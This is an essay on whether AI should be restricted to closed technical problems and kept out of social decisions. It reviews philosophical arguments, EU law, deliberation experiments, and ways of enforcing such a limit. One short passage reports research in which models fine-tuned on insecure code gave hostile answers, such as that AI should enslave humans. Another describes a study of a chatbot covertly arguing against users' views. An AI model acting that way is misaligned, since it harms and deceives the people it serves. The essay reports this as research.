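The most ambitious claim that AI cannot work outside closed problems comes from an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue as follows:

1. To match human intelligence, engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
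2. To do that, they would need a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. AI that matches human intelligence is therefore impossible.

A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, has parts and boundaries that change over time. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and small differences at the start can become large ones later. The weather and the stock market are both complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith are enthusiastic about AI for narrow tasks such as translation, but hold that it will never master human conversation or social life. They compare hoping that it will to hoping to build a perpetual motion machine.

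Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that "cannot" here could mean either that a task is logically impossible or that nobody yet knows how to do it. Turing proved that telling which programs stop is impossible in the first sense. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof about complex systems. They survey the known methods, find them inadequate, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue that no better ones will come. Their argument supports only the second, weaker claim.

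Rapaport also rejects the idea that AI must emulate people to be intelligent. It has to do what people do about as well as they do, but it can do it differently. A self-driving car would be a success if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if it still had some. Every model leaves things out, and people manage to act on incomplete models too.

In reply, Landgrebe and Smith deny demanding perfection. They say that mathematics cannot model even how a parrot copes with a new situation. But they still assume that engineers must be able to predict an intelligent system's behaviour before they can build it. The engineers who trained today's language models had no predictive theory of conversation. One section of the book is titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail", and the success of chatbots since then is strong evidence against that claim.

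The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, questions the idea that people cope with complex systems and computers do not. He asks whether individuals really cope with hurricanes, since computer models, despite their faults, are arguably the best tools anyone has for it. If relying on faulty models counts as coping, AI can cope too, and if it does not, people cannot cope either. Likewise, neither the town's council nor an AI system can predict exactly what a buy-out would do to the school, so this inability is no reason to trust one over the other.

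Simon also distinguishes copying an individual from building something of the same type. No model can predict to the square mile where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but a model can produce storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, an AI system would have to be intelligent in the way people generally are, but it would not have to copy anyone's brain. This is a good answer to the claim about AI, but it is less helpful to a council, which needs to know what will happen to one particular town. The argument from complexity therefore still counts to some extent against detailed long-range social forecasts, whoever makes them.

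The economist Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, uses decision theory to argue for a similar limit. Engineers build AI systems to maximise expected utility or something like it, but Savage's theory of expected utility applies only in small worlds. Naudé concludes that existing AI systems can only look before they leap and "cannot cross that bridge when it comes to it". He gives chatbots and search engines as examples of systems in small worlds, and thinks worries about AI pursuing the wrong goals may therefore be less urgent.

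This too is a claim about what AI can do, and it does not imply that people should keep AI out of anything. It also rests on a confusion between the closed problem that engineers solve when they train a language model and the open problems that users later bring to it. The model's answer to an open problem can be good even if expected utility theory does not guarantee that it is.

### Limiting power instead of subject matter

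The physicist Anthony Aguirre would let AI work on almost any subject but limit how powerful it becomes. His 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human* sets out what should remain legal in "Engineering the future", a chapter on "Tool AI". He considers the properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable. Systems with one of these properties cause the fewest problems, while those with two are more useful but riskier. Aguirre would forbid systems that combine high levels of all three.

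He thinks people would give up less than they expect, because many of the best systems are narrow. AlphaFold, for example, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into the language model GPT-4. People would also have to keep the important decisions for themselves. Any system that acted on its own would need a guarantee, meaning a figure for its chance of failure and a good reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the system off. So far, engineers can produce such proofs only for short programs and simple properties.

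Keep The Future Human encourages using AI on social questions. An AI system could gather the views of millions of residents and let officials "talk to a city". It could help hostile groups understand each other, mediate disputes, or find a way out when everyone is waiting for someone else to act first. Aguirre is much more cautious about automating court judgments and decisions about life and death. Under his proposal, an AI system could interview every household in the town and report what people on each shore fear, but the council would still decide.

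Aguirre admits that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because a very general and capable system may be easy for anyone to make autonomous. He also judged the permitted tools to be "probably" manageable only as long as they stayed comparable to the best systems available when he wrote, and the best systems have since improved a great deal.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system is dangerous only if it combines intelligence with goals and the ability to act on the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would therefore have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to calculate how likely an answer is to be true. If two theories explained the data equally well and only one predicted that a project would do harm, the system would put the chance of harm at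 50% instead of picking one theory.

The Scientist AI would answer "questions of any type", so the council could ask it how likely the school is to close after a buy-out. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the answers could influence events. One of their remedies is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. If 35% of the town's households would accept a buy-out without seeing a forecast, the system would answer 35%. But in the earlier example, publishing a forecast f led a share 0.2 + 0.6f to accept, so if the council published 35%, 41% would accept. The remedy stops the system from choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts, but the published figure is wrong. A second copy of the system could also withhold harmful predictions, such as one that might sway an election.

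Like Solomonoff's prior, the design favours simple theories, so its answers depend partly on the language used to express them, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. They also say that the system could miss a good theory because it cannot examine every one. They would give it every theory that scientists have proposed, which ought to include theories about how a sea wall affects a river. But the system would supply only probabilities, so the council would still have to decide how much a neighbourhood is worth.

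Using the Scientist AI as a "guardrail" that checks other AI systems' proposed actions would again require value judgements. It would consider every plausible interpretation of a safety rule and block an action if the chance of violating at least one of them was too high. This makes sense for a request to design a weapon, but it would work badly for the town's shoreline, because every option harms someone on some plausible interpretation. For example, a buy-out breaks up a neighbourhood, and a high wall sends waves to the next village. Somebody would have to decide which interpretations count, and the residents disagree about that.

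Users can also supply the goals that the system lacks. Someone could repeatedly ask it what a person with a certain aim would do next, and carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say technical protections would need the support of laws and treaties.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act is a law already in force, and it restricts particular uses. Its original list of banned practices had eight entries. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that amendments in 2026 withdrew none of them and added two. With some exceptions and in simplified form, the Act now bans:

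- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in such ways
- "social scoring", or treating people badly because of unrelated or disproportionate judgments about their behaviour or character
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
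- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexuality
- identifying people in public places from live biometric data for police purposes, except in a few serious situations
- making realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent
- making child sexual abuse material

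The last two bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that violating them can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the bans can also apply to providers of general image generators who have not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures" against such images.

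The list does not follow the line between closed and open problems. Generating an image is a well-defined technical task, yet the Act bans some images because of what they do to people. In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the members responsible for the amendments, says that the apps humiliate and degrade real people, overwhelmingly women. The bans on social scoring and on predicting crime are closer to the worries about decision theory, but they are also narrow. The police may still use AI to help assess a suspect whom people have already linked to a crime by verifiable facts.

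The Act sets conditions on the use of AI in most social decisions instead of banning it. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes deciding who receives welfare benefits or a university place, and helping judges to interpret the law, which would have alarmed Weizenbaum. Organisations may use AI for these purposes if they meet requirements such as human oversight. The 2026 amendments postponed those requirements by 16 months, to December 2027. None of the Act's ten bans would stop the town's council from asking an AI system which project to choose.

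### Does AI's competence end at closed problems?

Claims that AI cannot work outside closed problems can be tested, and mathematics is a useful place to start. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

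Nobody had found these proofs before, so the results refute the idea that AI can only repeat its training data, which is roughly how Landgrebe and Smith described ChatGPT in 2024. The results also count against confining AI to small worlds in the strict sense, because nobody could have examined every possible proof in advance, any more than a chess player can examine every game. However, the results don't refute all of the argument from complexity. Turbulence is one of its main examples, and the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't let anyone predict a turbulent flow.

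But mathematics is closed in one important way, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted this kind of independent check. Even if a system could predict exactly what mathematicians find persuasive, it could not get a false proof past a sound checker. A council has no comparable way to check a decision about its shoreline.

Software work is somewhat less closed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and has lately doubled about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours. Nobody can plan for every error that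 may turn up in a task that long, so the models must be able to handle at least some errors as they arise. METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work, which includes research without a single right answer. Its report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the work by hand, giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% of the standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

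The two leading models were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but 17 points apart on real work. Success on checkable tasks is therefore an unreliable guide to success on open-ended ones, and a council shouldn't trust a model's advice just because the model is good at mathematics. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so letting one choose between its own plan and the council's would be unwise.

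Even so, performance at 82% of a professional standard is far from incompetent. The evidence fits a gradual decline as tasks become harder to check, rather than a sudden failure where closed problems end. But it does not cover the hardest social decisions. Epoch AI's staff could grade the models because they agreed well enough on what good research looks like. No grade for the town's whole decision would satisfy the people on both shores, because they disagree about what would make the shoreline good. Researchers could still test parts of the work, such as whether a system identifies the river water trapped behind the wall, or whether the people on each shore accept its summary of their views.

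## What such a restriction would leave out

Confinement would stop the council from asking an AI system what the town's plan had overlooked or what the people on both shores might accept. Critics object that this restriction is too narrow. Watson and colleagues argue that refusing to use machine learning can also do great social harm. They mention models that learn from accident records and help engineers redesign dangerous roads.

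### Help with disagreements

The best-known evidence that AI can help people with open questions comes from the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people on social and political questions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

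1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept, for example 32.
3. Another model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner or a few of the leaders.
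5. The members criticise the statement, and the system produces new ones in the same way.

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, only a small advantage over the 50% that would mean no preference. But disagreement within groups fell after AI mediation and did not fall after discussions without a mediator. The system also took seconds where human mediators took minutes, so a council could use it for groups that would otherwise have no mediator.

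Agreement does not guarantee a good decision. Both shores of the town agreed to the breakwater, which was certain to lose money. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts the critic Volpe's related objection that a system aimed at consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, because Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus.

The developers also have to decide how much each person's agreement counts. Suppose three residents would rate one statement 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the least satisfied resident. Researchers tried both ways of choosing in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. In the 2024 experiments, the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave minorities more weight than that.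 People would disagree about whether this is fair, so the developers have already answered one of the open questions the mediator is supposed to help with.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 879 people who discussed, in groups of three, how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, though most groups already agreed so closely that there was little room for improvement. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but it did not equalize how much each person spoke.

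The facilitators also affected where the money went. With one type, the average share for a women's charity was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without a facilitator. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more official by repeating them. Parisi and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, but it gives councils a reason to doubt that a facilitator without a vote must be neutral.

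An AI system that only asked questions did better. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. Before discussing a policy, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups then had better discussions, and about 62% of them scored above the median video group. Written questions made no detectable difference. The chatbot's benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed at the start.

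The score in that experiment measured how well people justified their views and responded to each other, not whether they reached a good conclusion. The language model that ran the chatbot also did the scoring, although Li and colleagues checked its scores against those of another model and human readers.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI's influence on opinions. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues before answering again. In the paper's experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed policies with one of six AI models or, as a control, chatted about travel. Across 65 proposals, the AI conversations about policy tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. The polls had also narrowed the gap between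 Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the AI conversations did not. Perhaps people can learn facts from a chatbot but need to meet their opponents to soften towards them.

A defender of confinement can fairly reply that these benefits are modest and come mostly from short online experiments, none of which showed a group making a better decision. Human facilitators could also ask the chatbot's questions, and Li and colleagues did not test whether they would do it as well as the chatbot. But few towns can afford a facilitator for every three residents.

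Governments are already using AI in this way. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes a study of 50 cases from 22 countries. The most common uses include translating and making sense of large numbers of comments. A defender of the restriction might allow translation, because a bilingual resident can check it. It is less clear whether they would allow sorting, because anyone can check that the system has counted every comment, but residents may disagree about whether it has grouped them fairly.

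### The human alternative

The town's human advisers overlooked the river. People, like AI, work with incomplete lists and disputed values, so these problems alone don't justify excluding AI. A fair test would compare how well the council decides with and without AI.

Courts have come closest to running such a test. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial that randomized whether a judge received a computer's risk assessment before setting bail. The assessments did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and according to the paper, replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them less accurate. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Newer models might do better, but so far this evidence gives no reason to replace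 judges and little reason to fear that they will simply follow AI recommendations.

People can be held to account, which gives defenders of confinement an argument that does not depend on accuracy. Residents can question their councillors, demand reasons and vote them out. Councillors can also change the question. If a resident says the real question is why poor families live on the low ground, the council can put the three projects aside and discuss housing instead. Ji argues that people must be able to contest and revise the aims of a decision as well as the means.

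Accountability works imperfectly for decisions whose effects take decades to appear, because the councillors who approve a sea wall may have retired before anyone knows whether it works. People are also not the only ones who can think of changing the question. A language model might well suggest housing if someone asked it what the plan had missed, but it has no authority to make the town discuss housing. That is a strong reason for the council to keep the decision, but not for it to refuse a useful suggestion.

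Levine suggests that AI resembles a social institution, such as a market or a body of law, more than it resembles a human brain. Like these institutions, AI takes in contributions from a vast number of people and produces results according to rules. On this view, AI can answer wicked problems, much as markets and courts do. But Levine worries that people will accept its answers because they are quick, cheap and not clearly worse than human ones, and so lose the intrinsic value of deciding for themselves. Better AI would not remove that worry, because its answers would be even more tempting.

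### Technical results with social consequences

AI restricted to technical problems would still affect society. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

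The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Breaking a scheme with n bits of strength takes about 2ⁿ steps, so halving 128 bits reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, or by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

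Finding the attack on HAWK was a closed problem, because experts can check whether an attack works. But somebody also had to decide which scheme to attack, whom to warn and when to publish, and no calculation settles those questions. Publishing put no users at risk, because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. If banks had been using it, publishing immediately would have helped thieves, but staying silent would have left customers exposed to anyone else who found the same weakness.

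Confinement does leave these choices to people, but they may have to make them much faster when a machine can find in days what experts missed in years. The case also shows that a problem's subject is a poor guide to how much harm its solution could do. Confinement would allow an AI system to break a signature scheme but not to help two neighbours discuss a footpath. Anyone who wants confinement to prevent harm therefore needs a separate rule for dangerous technical work. Someone who supports confinement for Weizenbaum's reason, that some decisions belong to people, does not face this difficulty.

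### A line that moves

Chip layout, Recht's example of a problem well suited to optimisation, became suitable only once designers had switched to standard parts. They could then apply a method called simulated annealing, as Farrell recounts in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*. A program starts with some arrangement of the parts and tries random changes. It keeps every improvement, and sometimes keeps a change for the worse so that it does not get stuck with a mediocre layout. In the usual version, if a change lengthens the wiring by Δ, the program accepts it with probability

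e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a number that the program gradually lowers. If Δ is 2, the program accepts the change 37% of the time when T is 2, but only 2% of the time when T has fallen to 0.5.

A list of closed problems written before this work might have left out chip layout. Farrell finds no general way to tell beforehand which problems machine learning can handle, so any list written today will probably be out of date soon. Nobody currently knows how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistical measure, for example, but engineers keep extending where self-driving cars can drive.

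Farrell also mentions making driving easier for a computer by removing unpredictable human drivers and cyclists from the roads. This gives defenders of confinement a good reply. Engineers could standardise the parts of a chip without wronging anyone, but a city that bans bicycles to suit self-driving cars has made a social decision, and cyclists should have a say in it. Likewise, the council could turn the shoreline into a closed problem by ruling that only property values count, but the residents would still disagree about whether that was right.

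The line therefore moves for two reasons. One is that engineers find a better method, and lawmakers can reasonably update their list in response. The other is that somebody closes a problem by leaving out what other people care about. In that case the dispute about values remains, and so does the case for leaving the decision to people.

### Informing a decision without making it

These arguments support a middle position: AI may inform open decisions but not make them. The council could ask an AI system for overlooked options, summaries of residents' views and objections to its plan, and then vote. It would still get most of the help AI can offer, and the councillors would remain answerable.

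"Informing" covers several kinds of help, however. Benk and Sokol distinguish help with the choice itself, help with how to choose, and help with the structure of the decision, meaning its goals, options and criteria. The person who drew up the town's table did most of the deciding, even though help with structure sounds the most modest of the three. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further by proposing AI representatives that deliberate in people's place, since even with an AI mediator people still have to find time to read, write and come back. A council that consulted such representatives would still make the final decision, but it would hear from models of its residents instead of the residents.

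The middle position also depends on people being able to reject bad advice, and several experiments suggest that they often don't. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) calls the result "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept AI's answers uncritically instead of reasoning for themselves. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. People got about 46% of the problems right on their own, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong.

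AI also seems to make people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people questions about obscure visual details in films. Their AI system nearly always answered these questions incorrectly. The table shows the results of one of their five experiments, in which some participants could ask for AI advice and some gained or lost money with each answer.

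| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know", no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Said "I don't know", money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

People offered money asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still did worse than people without AI. Someone who doesn't know a film can at least decline to answer. A council that loses the habit of saying "we don't know" may build a wall based on a confident guess.

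Experience can teach people when to distrust an adviser, but only if they find out whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Participants had written down their own answers before the conversations, so forming an opinion first does not seem to be enough to protect people from bad advice.

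Benk and Sokol point out that people can't match their trust in a system to its reliability unless they have some way to tell when it is right. This requirement is a serious problem for open decisions. The council may wait thirty years to learn whether a wall was wise, and it will never see how the town would have fared with a buy-out. It could test the system on smaller questions with known answers, such as how high the river rose in past floods, but good results there would be little evidence that its advice on what the town should value is reliable.

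People may defer to AI on moral questions too. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against accepted norms. An AI model that gave reasons for its answers influenced participants about as much as a human majority did.

Other evidence suggests that AI has less influence outside the laboratory. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) designed a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or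 21 points. The difference arose largely because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the covert group never heard the argument. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when they had incentives.

A council that asks an AI system which project to choose has raised the subject itself, so its situation is closer to the open conversation than to the hidden one. But councillors know their town better than most people know obscure films, and they have opponents who will look for mistakes in the advice. The research on judges also suggests that professionals can be hard to influence. Nobody has yet measured how far councils defer to AI on decisions like the town's, and these experiments support caution more than any particular estimate.

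Asylum decisions in Britain show how much AI can influence a decision that an official still makes. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that since April 2026 the interior ministry has used a language model to summarise interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims. The ministry checked 203 summaries, and 45 failed. Claimants may correct the transcript, but nobody shows them the summary or tells them it exists. An official who relies on a faulty summary may reject a claim without learning what the claimant said, and the claimant, who is best able to spot the mistake, cannot point it out.

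## Whether such a restriction could be enforced

A government that wanted to confine AI despite these objections could apply its rule to the training, release or use of a model. To enforce a rule on training, an inspector would have to know what the model has learned. A rule on release depends on who gets copies, and a rule on use depends on what people ask for.

### Taking people out of the training data

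The restriction would be easier to enforce on specialised systems, because an inspector can check that AlphaFold's training data is about proteins. The leading models are general, so one that can calculate the load on a sea wall can also advise a councillor on how to persuade voters to approve the wall. To make such a model purely technical, the developer would have to remove text about human affairs from the data before training.

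Most web text is about subjects other than science and technology. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned collection of web pages into 24 topics. Science and technology made up 4.1% of it, about half the share of politics or entertainment. Adding software, hardware and industry brings the technical share to about 13%. In a newer collection, *FLUX* (2026), science and technology make up 7.09%, still less than health, business or entertainment.

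An eighth of the web is still a lot of text, but models seem to learn things from ordinary text that they don't learn from technical text. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of topics. A mixture chosen to help with MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, was 26% science and technology. It raised the exam score from 30.3% to 32.3% but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense from 57.5% to 52.7%. The mixture chosen for the common-sense test had nearly three times the usual share of text about homes and hobbies.

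Sorting pages by topic would also leave many descriptions of people in the data. Each page is sorted by its main topic, so a page about flood engineering would stay in even if half of it described a town's argument over who should pay.

Filtering training data works when the target is narrow. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons, about 8% of the documents, before training models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models did badly on questions about that subject but no worse than unfiltered models on unrelated ones. A more selective version of the filter needed less than 1% of the computing used for training, too little to be an obstacle.

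Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, went further by removing individual words and phrases about medicine from the training data. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation. It scored near chance on two medical exams. Filtering lowered its biology scores slightly and left its scores on other subjects about the same.

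O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It seems to work less well against general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Knowledge of how people bargain, take offence or change their minds appears in almost everything people write, so it would probably be much harder to filter out than instructions for making a pathogen.

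Users can also supply information that a developer has removed. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a summary of the relevant research, the models answered questions about it well. A council could do the same by pasting in its residents' letters.

Retraining is another way to restore what is missing. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. A model with a billion parameters needed about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly one book. They then added active suppression, in which every 50 ordinary training steps were followed by one that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. This was a large improvement, since retraining then took 2.09 million tokens, or about twenty books, but that much medical text is still not hard to find.

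O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million tokens of retraining, but that experiment tested them with exam questions on a much narrower subject. All these models were also far smaller than the leading ones.

### Narrow lessons with wide effects

A regulator might instead let developers start with a general model and require that any further training be technical. The records of that training would be a poor guide to what the model could do afterwards. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one model on mathematics alone, in two ways. Its average score on four tests of skills such as conversation and following instructions rose from 45.7 to 53.2 when they rewarded correct answers, but fell to 29.0 or lower when they had it imitate worked solutions.

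Other experiments found less transfer. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), gains from training on mathematics carried over only weakly to other fields, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that skill at logic and puzzles came mainly from training on them. An inspector would therefore have to test the finished model on social questions, whatever subject the developer had trained it on last.

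Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so on the same questions. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

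*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two. Stopping training early avoided the effect in five of the seven runs that showed it, while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help, but they tracked training in fewer models. The problem therefore looks manageable for a careful developer. The result is less reassuring for a regulator, because the two affected models were among the largest tested.

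### After the weights are out

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. Some developers keep them secret and let people use the model only through a website or app. Others publish them, so anyone with enough hardware can run or retrain the model without telling anybody.

The French company Mistral presented its trillion-parameter model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026. Mistral planned to publish the weights after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). It published them on 29 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training had meanwhile improved the model's coding and cyber defence.

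Officials can therefore examine a model before its release, at least when the developer cooperates. Such tests are useful for finding out whether the model helps people attack computer networks. They would be less useful for confinement, because they would quickly show that a general model can discuss a buy-out. The government would then have to forbid the release or accept every use that followed.

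A licence is a weak way to enforce such a restriction. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), anyone may use the model freely unless they sell hosting of it to others. That condition gives Mistral some hold over companies that rent the model out, but it does not cover the questions their customers ask. Mistral also advertises that buyers can customise the model and run it on their own machines.

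Hardware provides a better check for now. Even at four bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Most people who want to use Large 4 will need a hosting company, which a government can regulate. A ministry, a university or a criminal group with its own server can avoid that check, and smaller models run on laptops.

*Keep The Future Human* recommends strong restrictions on publishing powerful models, because users can remove the safeguards. Such restrictions would come too late for Large 4, since nobody can recall the copies. They could still affect which models people have in 2028, when a model from 2026 will probably be outdated. But they would have to apply outside Europe too, since the best open models from China are ahead of Large 4, according to Cornelißen.

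### What people ask

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. The best public data on what they ask are a year older. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported 18 billion messages a week and classified a large sample. About 1.9% of the sample concerned relationships and personal reflection, which would be some 340 million messages a week. Nearly 30% sought practical guidance on anything from schoolwork to health.

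People also ask chatbots about politics. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in Britain for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

Governments also use AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and Mistral's chatbot for a second opinion. That year, the Scottish government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures.

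To enforce such a restriction, a company would have to judge every message. If 2% of 18 billion weekly messages asked for forbidden advice, a filter that caught 95% of those and blocked 1% of the rest would stop 342 million forbidden messages and 176 million permitted ones each week. About a third of the blocks would be mistakes, and 18 million forbidden messages would still get through.

A more accurate filter would reduce these numbers, but it could not settle what counts as a social question. If a rule permits closed problems, anybody who can turn a social question into a closed problem can get it past the rule. For example, a councillor could enter the town's table with three probabilities and ask which row has the highest average. This is arithmetic, and a filter that blocked it would also have to block many homework problems. The councillor would learn that the low wall ranks first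 without asking the system a question about politics.

### How particular bans have fared

Bans on particular uses are easier to apply, because an inspector can look for a product or a practice instead of a type of question. The European Union's first AI bans took effect in February 2025, and authorities gained the power to fine violators that August. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may use AI to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees', even though the software may be identical. The rule is still workable, because employees may find out that their employer is monitoring them and can complain.

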